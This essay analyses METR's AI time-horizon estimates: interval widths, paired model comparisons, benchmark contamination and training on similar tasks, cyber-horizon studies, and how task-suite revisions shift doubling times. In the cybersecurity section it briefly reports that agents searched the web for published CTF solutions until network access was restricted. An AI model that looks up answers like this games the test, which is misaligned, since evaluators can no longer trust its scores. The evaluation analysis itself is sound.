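In its March analysis, METR judged that reasonable changes to the method generally leave the estimates inside the published intervals. This is reassuring about the curve, but the estimates stay inside partly because the intervals are so wide.

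The interval also doesn't cover work unlike the tasks in the suite, because it comes from resampling those software tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on TH1 was 122 minutes, with an interval of 59 to 252 minutes, but METR's January note puts the same model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Timing different people on the tasks can also move an estimate far outside its confidence interval. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside contractors work on real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue was that the bootstrap did not yet recompute the family weights. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes. Horizons on such work would be several times shorter if measured in maintainers' time rather than contractors'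 time.

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 gives a partial test of the intervals. METR's table has both estimates for seven models, and for six of them the new horizon falls inside the old interval. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower end of 4.0. TH1.1 kept most of the original tasks, which should have kept its estimates closer to the old ones, so one miss in seven is more surprising than it would be with an entirely new suite, where it would be unremarkable. A bootstrap doesn't account for a shift in the difficulty of the tasks, which METR suspects happened here.

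### Comparing two models

Two models can sometimes be ranked even if their confidence intervals overlap, especially when both attempted the same tasks. If a suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks at some length, both models' estimated horizons rise, and the ratio between them changes less than either estimate does.

Kwa and colleagues measured how far models succeed on the same tasks. The correlation between two models' success rates was about 0.73 on average, largely because every model does worse on longer tasks. After they allowed for task length and each model's ability, it was 0.38. If σ is the standard error of each model's ln h and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the standard error of the difference is

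σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If each log horizon has standard error σ, the difference between two of them has standard error 1.41σ when their errors are independent. With a correlation of ρ = 0.38, it is 1.11σ, if the correlation in success rates is a fair guide to the correlation in horizon errors. When each 95% interval extends a factor of two each way, the intervals stop overlapping only once one horizon is four times the other. But a ratio of 2.7 is statistically significant at the 5% level if the errors are independent, and 2.2 is enough with the correlation.

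By this calculation, a doubling would fall slightly short of significance even with intervals much narrower than Opus 4.6's. Lee noted that Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. METR wrote in its January note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

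An evaluator can compare two models more precisely by taking the difference between their success rates on each task. Tasks that both models always solve, or both always fail, contribute a difference of zero and add no noise. METR's published intervals don't have this advantage because the software resamples separately for each model.

METR's task-by-task comparison of Vivaria and Inspect was a paired test of this kind. It found a significant difference even though GPT-4o's intervals in the two systems, 4.2 to 18.1 minutes and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes, mostly overlap.

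The result of a paired test depends on the tasks that only one of the models solves. Suppose that model A solves 16 of 31 long tasks and model B solves 21. If B solves everything A does and five more, all five disagreements favor B. Equally good models would produce such a one-sided split, in either direction, about 6% of the time. If B instead solves ten tasks that A fails, and A solves five that B fails, the totals are still 16 and 21, but equally good models would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time.

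These percentages assume the tasks are unrelated. When tasks come in families, it is safer to treat each family as the unit of analysis, as Nguyen and Fithian did with the 79 families when comparing their statistical models with METR's. A paired test can show that one AI model is better on the suite, but it doesn't measure how much longer that model's horizon is.

### Why the trend is firmer than its points

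Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval extends at most about 20% from the estimate, while the intervals for individual models often extended a factor of two. Errors shared by every model don't affect the slope of the trend, and errors that differ between models partly average out. The horizons also range from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly 12 doublings, so halving o3's horizon would remove only one of them.

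Forecasts also depend more on the horizon's growth rate than on its starting value. In an example from the same paper, the horizon starts at 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, so it reaches one month of work after 4.8 years. A starting horizon half as long would delay that by 0.6 years, but a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

A trend estimated over a shorter period is less certain because there are fewer models and they cover fewer doublings. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days on TH1, with an interval of 129 to 211 days.

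An interval for a trend, like the interval for a single model, assumes a particular curve. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss forecast when horizons would reach 125 years. The 95% interval was June 2031 to October 2033 assuming steady exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 assuming accelerating growth. Both curves fit the existing data about equally well, so neither interval covers the full uncertainty.

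### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

Some jobs are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 99% horizon would be useful. For Opus 4.5's first estimate, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and a slope of 0.58, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of six seconds. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.87, it gives about a minute and a half. Both figures are extrapolations that depend on how the curve behaves far from 50%.

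A real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to METR's January note. That number makes sense because an agent with a true success rate of 99% would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. At 300 tasks per doubling, covering only the nine doublings from four minutes to 32 hours would take 2,700 tasks, while TH1.1 has 228 in total.

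The tasks have to be diverse because rare failures matter most at this level, and a narrow set could miss the kind of task the agent fails. They also have to be almost free of faults, which is hard. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, contain errors, according to Lee.

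## Checking whether training on similar tasks raised the score

METR's confidence intervals also don't account for what a model was trained on. If a developer trained its model on the test tasks, or on many similar ones, the model may have a long horizon on the suite but do much worse at other work. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. METR's suite includes CTFs, many other CTFs are public with solutions, and developers have reasons both to train on CTFs and to avoid doing so.

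### Four kinds of overlap

The table uses CTFs to show what a model might have met in training.

| Training included | Example | Is the horizon right for new tasks like those in the suite? | Is it right for other work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test task itself | The same CTF, or a published account of its solution | No, too long | No, too long |
| A near-copy | The same vulnerable program with new names and a new hidden string | No, too long | No, too long |
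| Tasks of the same kind | Hundreds of other CTFs | Yes | No, too long |
| Tasks that build general skill | Debugging and reading unfamiliar code | Yes | Yes, as far as the skill carries over |

Nguyen and Fithian use a definition in which a horizon describes a whole population of tasks, and the suite is a sample from that population. A model that has memorized the sampled tasks succeeds on them more often than on the rest of the population, so its estimated horizon is too long, whatever the estimate is used for. This is contamination, and training on near-copies of the tasks has a similar effect.

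Training on similar tasks doesn't make the estimate wrong in this sense, because the definition doesn't depend on how a model learned its skills. A model that has practiced on hundreds of CTFs really will solve more new ones. The error comes from applying its horizon to kinds of work it hasn't practiced.

Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon in every subject, with a slope of 0.87, and CTFs make up a quarter of the suite at every length. Its developer then trains it on CTFs until its CTF horizon is 16 hours. The task length at which its average success across the suite is 50% rises to 3 hours and 12 minutes. That is the correct horizon for this mix of tasks, but it is a fifth of the model's horizon on CTFs and 60% longer than its horizon on the other tasks.

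How much training on similar tasks matters depends on what the horizon is used for. METR wants to know whether developers might lose control of their models, and skill at hacking or machine-learning research is relevant to that however the model acquired it. But a horizon raised by such training would mislead an employer who wants to hand over two-hour bookkeeping tasks, or anyone comparing two developers' models as general workers when only one developer trains on CTFs.

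A near-copy of a task is hard to distinguish from another task of the same kind. Many beginners' CTFs involve exploiting the same mistake, such as encrypting two messages with the same key, so a model that has solved 50 of these has in effect seen the next one.

### A documented case: SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is easiest to demonstrate on benchmarks made from public material. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model has to write a code change that passes hidden tests. The original programmers' fixes are public, and many AI developers train on the projects that contain them. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

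OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task's description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized, and could change its approach between turns. A judge model graded how much task-specific information each answer contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

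All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash output a task's description and the changed line of code when given only the task's ID. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

The probe shows exposure but not how much it raised the scores. OpenAI found one way that memorization helps. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them so flawed that even the best model or human would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In one, the tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a model that has memorized the fix doesn't have to guess the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the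 parameter that the tests required.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models had little room to improve without memorized solutions or lucky guesses.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. But a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

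### METR's public and private tasks

METR's suite is less exposed because METR withholds most of its tasks. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 have public text and solutions: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. Each public listing includes a request that developers not train on it. METR requires the companies running the models to keep no data from tests on the private tasks.

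In its March 2026 analysis, METR recalculated every horizon from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that this comparison would reveal wholesale memorization. Suppose a model that would solve 70% of the 34 public tasks without memorizing any had memorized them all. It would gain about ten successes, raising its accuracy on the whole suite by 4.5 percentage points. If the tasks were spread evenly over the suite's 17 doublings of length, this would lengthen its time horizon by about two-thirds. The shifts METR saw in most models amount to only one or two tasks, but they could still include the effect of memorizing a few public tasks.

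Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve.

| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which does worse", a research question | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
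| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a model to solve programming contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting good training settings from small experiments | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

METR asked Anthropic about these results, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran what it called simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench task information. METR noted that the model was also strong at optimization in Anthropic's own tests. It suspects that the fall just shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

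That reading is plausible, and 7 hours 11 minutes is well inside the original interval of 5 to 66 hours. But the split between public and private tasks can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench problem is public, so removing the public tasks removes that whole kind of work and leaves no private RE-Bench problems for comparison. The estimate would have fallen in much the same way whether Opus 4.6 had memorized solutions, trained on similar problems or become better at optimization in general.

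If Anthropic's answer is accurate, it rules out training on the test tasks but not training on similar ones. Simple checks may also miss something that a persistent 15-turn probe would reveal.

The split between public and private tasks can't detect training on similar tasks in any subject. A developer that trains its model on thousands of CTFs improves the model's score about as much on METR's private CTFs as on the public ones, so the public and private estimates agree, just as they would for a model without that training.

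### Goel's argument about what developers train on

Goel's *How to game the METR plot* mainly argues that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on related tasks, without seeing any of METR's own. The HCAST paper describes every task in a list sorted by length, and most of those between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are CTFs or machine-learning engineering tasks. TH1 had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, so one or two more successes among them would noticeably lengthen a horizon in that range. A developer could generate practice tasks on the same subjects or buy them from data vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge.

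Goel thought developers probably did this for reasons other than looking good on METR's chart, and cited OpenAI's public statements that it targets these capabilities in its Codex coding models. He doubted METR's results would generalize because, in his view, the suite measures exactly what developers are concentrating on.

Goel guessed that Anthropic had avoided cybersecurity training, which might explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on tasks of two to four hours. Leaving out such training could instead lower the score, giving a model a time horizon too short for its ability at ordinary software work. In December 2025, Goel wondered whether Opus 4.5 still had the same gap.

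The task list is public and the number of tasks is small, but Goel had no data on what any developer had trained on. It is therefore conjecture that training on these subjects lengthened any model's horizon, or that avoiding them shortened Claude's.

In an update on his research into cyber horizons, Peters (2025) noted that scores on OpenAI's internal CTF benchmark rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Training on CTF tasks could explain such a fast rise, but so could better general skill at working with tools.

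The same update weakens the guess about Anthropic, at least for late 2025. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model that November, solved about 82% of a subset of CyBench, a public collection of professional-level CTFs, on the first attempt. Some of that success may come from contamination, because CyBench takes its tasks from past competitions.

### Separate horizons for cybersecurity

If a task suite covers subjects that developers train on to different degrees, an evaluator can calculate a separate time horizon for each. Sean Peters, a software engineer, did this for offensive cybersecurity in mid-2025. Following METR's method, Peters combined five datasets with 552 tasks.

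| Dataset | Tasks | Task lengths | Content | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Terminal commands | Estimates, some based on timed attempts |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Turning English into commands | AI-assisted estimates |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Beginners' CTFs | AI-assisted estimates |
| NYUCTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | University CTFs | AI-assisted estimates |
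| CyBench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | International CTFs | Time of the first team to solve each task |

Each model attempted every task once. On CTFs, an agent could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times, depending on the dataset. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, compared with the roughly one hour METR had found on its own suite, and the horizon was doubling about every five months.

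Peters thought it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data. He cited research in which contamination raised accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and by a negligible amount on others. If accuracy rose by 14 points across a whole suite with task lengths spread evenly over 17 doublings, the estimated time horizon would grow about fivefold. He also found that models searched the web for published CTF solutions until he restricted their network access.

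Six minutes is a short horizon for models that had probably seen many of the answers. This is some evidence that CTF training had not yet made models exceptionally strong at cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that they were ten times weaker at it than at software. Peters based his longest task times on elite competition teams, who probably work much faster than METR's contractors, and a limit of 25 tool uses may have stopped agents that would have succeeded. All of his data on longer tasks came from CTFs, and he had few tasks longer than about ten minutes.

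Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, published a study of cyber horizons in 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the study used seven benchmarks, including CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which test vulnerabilities in real software. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. The doubling time was 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024.

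A change of method probably explains most of the rise from six minutes to three hours. The best model in Peters's first study was OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out ten months before Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a six-minute horizon would have grown to only about 20 minutes in that time.

Opus 4.6's 3.2-hour horizon is also well below its horizon on METR's suite, even with the public tasks removed. The model could have had less training in cybersecurity than in software, but the token budget may explain the whole difference. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the Lyptus agents had two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

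The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates 80% horizons from its own cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in this setup. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

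AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software tasks over the same period. If cyber training had been the main cause of progress in cybersecurity, one might expect horizons to grow faster there than in software. The similar rates are more consistent with a general improvement, but they are also consistent with developers training heavily on both subjects. The two measures also overlap, because METR's suite contains some CTFs.

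AISI's estimates for the strongest models, like METR's, are based on few long tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five in every run, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but they failed so few long tasks that AISI could not say by how much.

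One of AISI's comparisons comes closer to testing for training on similar tasks. AISI tests models on short, self-contained tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent must attack in dozens of steps. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Heavy training on CTF-like tasks would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because ordinary weakness at long tasks would also produce it and the two Opus models came out only three months apart.

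### Does practice explain which tasks models solve?

Training on similar tasks may also explain why agents do better on some long software tasks than their time horizons suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, built the MirrorCode benchmark with METR. In each task, an agent must rewrite an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table.

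According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The rewrite failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. Opus 4.6 had earlier completed the same program.

On METR's suite, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. Its curve predicts a 24% chance of success on a task that takes a person two 40-hour weeks and 8% on one that takes 17 weeks. One success on a task that long is therefore consistent with the curve, but METR thought agents generally did better on MirrorCode than on TH1.1. It suggested that MirrorCode's precise, checkable specifications make the tasks easier, that AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

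These explanations are hard to separate. Good documentation and many tests give an agent a clear target, and they also make it easy for an AI developer to turn a program into a training task that software can score. Open-source projects could supply many such tasks, but METR offered no evidence that any company uses them.

MirrorCode also has a contamination problem, because its target programs are mostly open source and models have probably seen the original code. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents successfully rewrote several programs that passed the screen and failed on programs that showed signs of memorization, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if memorization were the main cause of success.

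Programs that models remember well may also be larger or harder to rewrite, which would confound the comparison. In the results The Decoder reported, models reliably completed the small programs but none of the large ones. Epoch AI does not rule out that memory helped somewhat, but expects the ability to carry over to unfamiliar code. Three of the 25 target programs are private, which is too few for a precise comparison.

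A June 2026 analysis looked for the influence of practice inside METR's own suite. The analyst had GPT-5.4 enter each HCAST and RE-Bench task's test environment and rate the task on about 25 features. These included whether it resembled tasks that models probably train on, whether known methods were enough to solve it and whether an agent could cheaply check its own score. The analyst then compared the ratings with a residual for each task:

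residual = observed success rate − success rate predicted from task length

A positive residual means models do better on the task than expected for its length. The analyst averaged the residuals over four models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and chose in advance which features to test on the full suite.

Hardly any feature predicted the residuals. Only one, whether known methods were enough to solve the task, was statistically significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. The confidence intervals were wide, and the analyst called the study mostly a null result.

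This is weak evidence that training on similar tasks did not raise the score. GPT-5.4 had no access to developers' training data, so its judgments about which tasks resembled that data were guesses. Nearly all of METR's tasks are also technical problems that software can score, so they may be too alike for an effect to show. Errors in the human times add noise to every residual. The analyst still believes that much of the unevenness comes from how closely tasks resemble the training data and whether an agent can reach a solution through small improvements.

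### What the available checks can show

Private tasks are a good safeguard against contamination as long as they stay private. To measure how much the public tasks raise a score, an evaluator needs private tasks of the same subject and length. METR lacks these for RE-Bench. OpenAI advises anyone who posts test tasks to protect them with a password, and developers to respect canary strings. A canary string is unique text that marks a file as test material, so that developers who look for it can remove the file from their training data.

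New tasks give stronger protection, because a model can't have trained on a task written after its training ended, though it may have trained on near-copies. If a model does worse on new tasks than on old ones of the same length, the cause may be contamination or harder new tasks. METR suspects that its January 2026 revision changed the mix of difficulty. Testing older models on both sets would help distinguish these explanations, since harder tasks should lower every model's score.

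Refitting the horizon without one subject, such as CTFs, would show how much the estimate depends on that subject. METR in effect did this by leaving out RE-Bench. A large change would be a reason not to apply the result to other work, but it wouldn't show whether the model had special practice in the subject or was simply good at it. Leaving out a subject also discards scarce data. If ten of TH1.1's 31 long tasks belonged to the subject, removing them would widen the rough 95% interval for tasks near the horizon from a factor of 3.2 each way to about 4.2.

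Gains between successive models are more informative. Suppose a new model's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than its predecessor's on the CTFs but only five points higher on other tasks of similar length. Better general skill would usually raise both rates by similar amounts, so the difference suggests the new model was trained on CTFs. But some general skills, such as trying many approaches quickly, may help more with CTFs than with other work, so the difference isn't proof.

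An evaluator can also alter a task so that a remembered answer no longer works. For example, METR's hash-collision task uses a modified version of MD5, so an agent can't just copy a published attack. The best test gives the model both the original and an altered version of each task, with the same amount of work in both. If memory makes no difference, the model should be about as likely to solve only the altered version as only the original. If it solved six tasks only in their original form and none only in their altered form, that would be fairly strong evidence of memorization, because chance would produce a split this one-sided only about 3% of the time. But a model that has practiced on hundreds of CTFs would probably solve both versions, so altered tasks can't detect training on similar tasks.

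Only developers have direct evidence of whether they trained a model on similar tasks. Anthropic's answer about Opus 4.6 shows why the exact question matters, since a company could truthfully deny training on METR's public tasks after buying thousands of similar ones. An evaluator could ask how many CTFs and machine-learning research problems went into training, when the developer added them, and whether anyone modeled them on HCAST's published descriptions. Outsiders usually can't verify the answers, and a developer may not know everything in its vendors' data or its copies of the web.

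## Adding longer tasks without breaking the trend

Adding new tasks protects a suite against contamination and is necessary once the suite is saturated. But a time horizon is an average over the kinds of tasks in the suite, so new tasks slightly change what it measures. If the next model has a longer horizon, part of the increase may come from the change in tasks.

Keeping the suite fixed avoids this problem for a while, but the trend can still bend once the strongest models solve nearly every task. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as its suite saturated. Correcting its regularization penalty, for example, shortened the 50% horizons of recent models much more than those of older ones.

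TH1.1 shows how quickly a task suite can become outdated. According to METR's February progress report (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 more than doubled the number of longer tasks when it came out in January 2026, but by May METR already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

An evaluator can continue a trend from an old task suite to a new one because task length in both is measured in hours of human work. But the two suites could still give different time horizons for the same model if the new tasks are harder or easier for AI than old tasks of the same length.

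### What METR changed in January 2026

To turn TH1 into TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. All the added tasks were HCAST tasks that had not been in the 2025 paper but had since passed METR's quality checks. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models.

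METR kept 155 of the original tasks in TH1.1 but left only 102 completely unchanged, which is 45% of the new suite. If METR changed none of the 66 SWAA tasks, which take people a few seconds each, then only 36 of TH1.1's 162 longer tasks are the same in both suites.

METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Its published comparison includes both the old and new estimates for seven of them.

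| Model | Release | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

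From TH1 to TH1.1, the estimated horizons fell for both older models and rose for all five newer ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on TH1 and 59 times on TH1.1, although neither model had changed.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A uniformly harder suite would have lowered every model's horizon, so the difference must vary with task length. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks of a few hours. The results would look like this if, compared with TH1 tasks of the same length, TH1.1's short tasks were harder and its long tasks were easier.

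Repairs to the tasks may also explain some of the rise. Fixing a confusing description or a scoring error can help a capable model, while a weak one fails the task either way. To the extent that this happened, the new figures for strong models correct earlier underestimates. Errors in human times could also raise the figures, since solving a task whose recorded time is too long inflates a model's estimated time horizon.

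### How the revision steepened the line

To find the doubling time, one fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. Lowering points on the left and raising points on the right makes the line steeper. The slope of a least-squares line is

growth rate = Σ(x − x̄)y / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is a model's release date in days, x̄ is the average release date, and y is the base-2 logarithm of the model's horizon, so the slope is in doublings per day. The doubling time is one divided by the slope. A change in a model's horizon affects the slope in proportion to how far the model's release date is from the average, so even a large change barely affects the slope if the model was released near the average date.

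Applying the formula to the seven models gives a doubling time of 174 days on TH1 and 138 days on TH1.1. One can also update only some of the horizons to see how much the slope of the trend line changes.

| Horizons taken from TH1.1 | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 174 days |
| The five models from 2025 | 163 days |
| The two GPT-4 models | 146 days |
| All seven | 138 days |

About three-quarters of the change in slope comes from the two GPT-4 models. They have the largest effect because they are far from the average date (November 2024) and their horizons fell a lot. Progress since 2023 therefore looks faster on TH1.1 mostly because the starting point is lower, and much less because the newest models look stronger.

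The starting point also lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so GPT-4's drop from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may reflect only a few more failures.

METR's own fits use more models but show nearly the same change. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 days on TH1.1. This is about a fifth shorter, which METR calls 20% more rapid progress, but the number of doublings per year rises by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. In a year, horizons would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

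Revising the task suite alone shifts the forecast date for a 167-hour horizon, or one month of full-time work, by nearly half a year. Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes is about five doublings short of that length. Five doublings take about two years and three months at the TH1 rate, and just under two years at the TH1.1 rate of 131 days per doubling.

The revision also made some growth look slower. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which came out three and a half months apart, the horizon roughly doubled on TH1 but grew by only half on TH1.1. Judging recent progress by those two models would suggest a speedup on TH1 but a slowdown on TH1.1.

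METR points out that 131 days is within TH1's confidence interval for the doubling time (129 to 211 days). This is only mildly reassuring, because the two suites share many tasks. The change is also larger than any ErnestScribbler got by treating human times differently.

The two figures describe somewhat different collections of tasks, so neither is the one true figure. TH1.1 is the better suite, with more long tasks and fewer faulty ones, and METR considers the change worthwhile. But the drop from 165 to 131 days is not evidence that AI progress sped up in January 2026.

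### Why the trend since 2019 did not move

The long-run doubling time barely changed, from 195.8 days before the revision to 196.5 after it. METR could not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks without large changes to the scaffold, so it kept their TH1 estimates and joined them to the TH1.1 estimates for later models. It calls the result a hybrid or "stitched" trend.

This stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three oldest models have the most influence on the slope and their horizons could not change. They have the most influence because they are furthest from the average release date. The GPT-4 models, which strongly affected the slope of the shorter line, are near the middle of the longer one, so they affect its slope less. Adding the three oldest release dates to the seven-model calculation reduces the revision's effect on the growth rate from 26% to about 3%.

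METR also found that a straight line fits the stitched trend slightly less well than it fit the original. This is expected, because lowering the middle points and raising the last ones bends the curve upwards. Some of that bend may be real acceleration, and some may come from the change of tasks.

### The November 2026 update

METR's next extension added harder tasks (TH2) with answers that can be checked. Kinniment and colleagues reported on November 20, 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that people are estimated to need far longer for the new tasks than for those in the original suite. The update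 also includes more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them.

The 27-hour figure depends on the new tasks because it is far above 16 hours, the point at which TH1.1 stopped being reliable. The starting point of about one hour in March 2025 comes from the older suites, so a doubling time that covers both periods depends on how well the two scales match.

An increase in the time horizon from one hour to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings. If the recorded lengths of the new tasks were twice as long as they should be, the true horizon would be 13.5 hours, which is one doubling less. A 3.6-month doubling time over that period would then become about 4.6 months. For a trend starting with GPT-2's two-second horizon, the same error would remove only one doubling out of nearly 16.

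A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Whether that is faster than before depends on the earlier figure one chooses.

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| TH1 and TH1.1, stitched | Since 2019 | 197 days |
| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |

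The new doubling time is shorter than TH1.1's since 2023, longer than TH1.1's since 2024, and about the same as TH1's since 2024. On the same suite, starting the trend line a year later shortens the doubling time by about a third, which is more than the January revision did. A comparison therefore needs the same starting date as well as the same tasks. These figures are easy to mix up. Newsroom America, for example, attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, which showed seven months. Four months is closer to TH1.1's figure for models since 2023.

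Plotting a single TH1.1 estimate and the new 27-hour figure on one chart would also be misleading. METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its estimate after the March correction is about 12 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the longest horizon would have doubled 2.5 times in the nine months to November, reaching 68 hours. The increase from 12 hours to 27 is little more than one doubling, so a reader might conclude that progress had slowed sharply.

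More likely, TH1.1 overestimated Opus 4.6. METR's estimate from private tasks alone, corrected for noise in the human times, was 5 hours and 20 minutes. From there, 2.5 doublings give 30 hours, close to the new figure. The match could be luck, since several other corrected estimates were higher, and the gap shrinks if the 27-hour model came out well before November. Still, it shows that an estimate from the saturated end of an old suite is a poor basis for linking that suite to a new one.

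The new tasks may also differ in kind from the shorter ones. Few projects that take a person several weeks have a result that a program can check. Exceptions include rewriting software to match a precise specification and maximizing a measured score, and models seem to be unusually good at both. If an evaluator adds only such tasks to a suite, a 27-hour horizon describes a narrower range of work than a one-hour horizon.

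### What longer tasks cost

To measure a 27-hour horizon well, an evaluator needs tasks much longer than 27 hours. A model with that horizon and a slope of 0.6, like Opus 4.6's, would succeed on 30% of tasks that take 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Without tasks of about that length, the evaluator would see too few failures to put an upper bound on the estimate.

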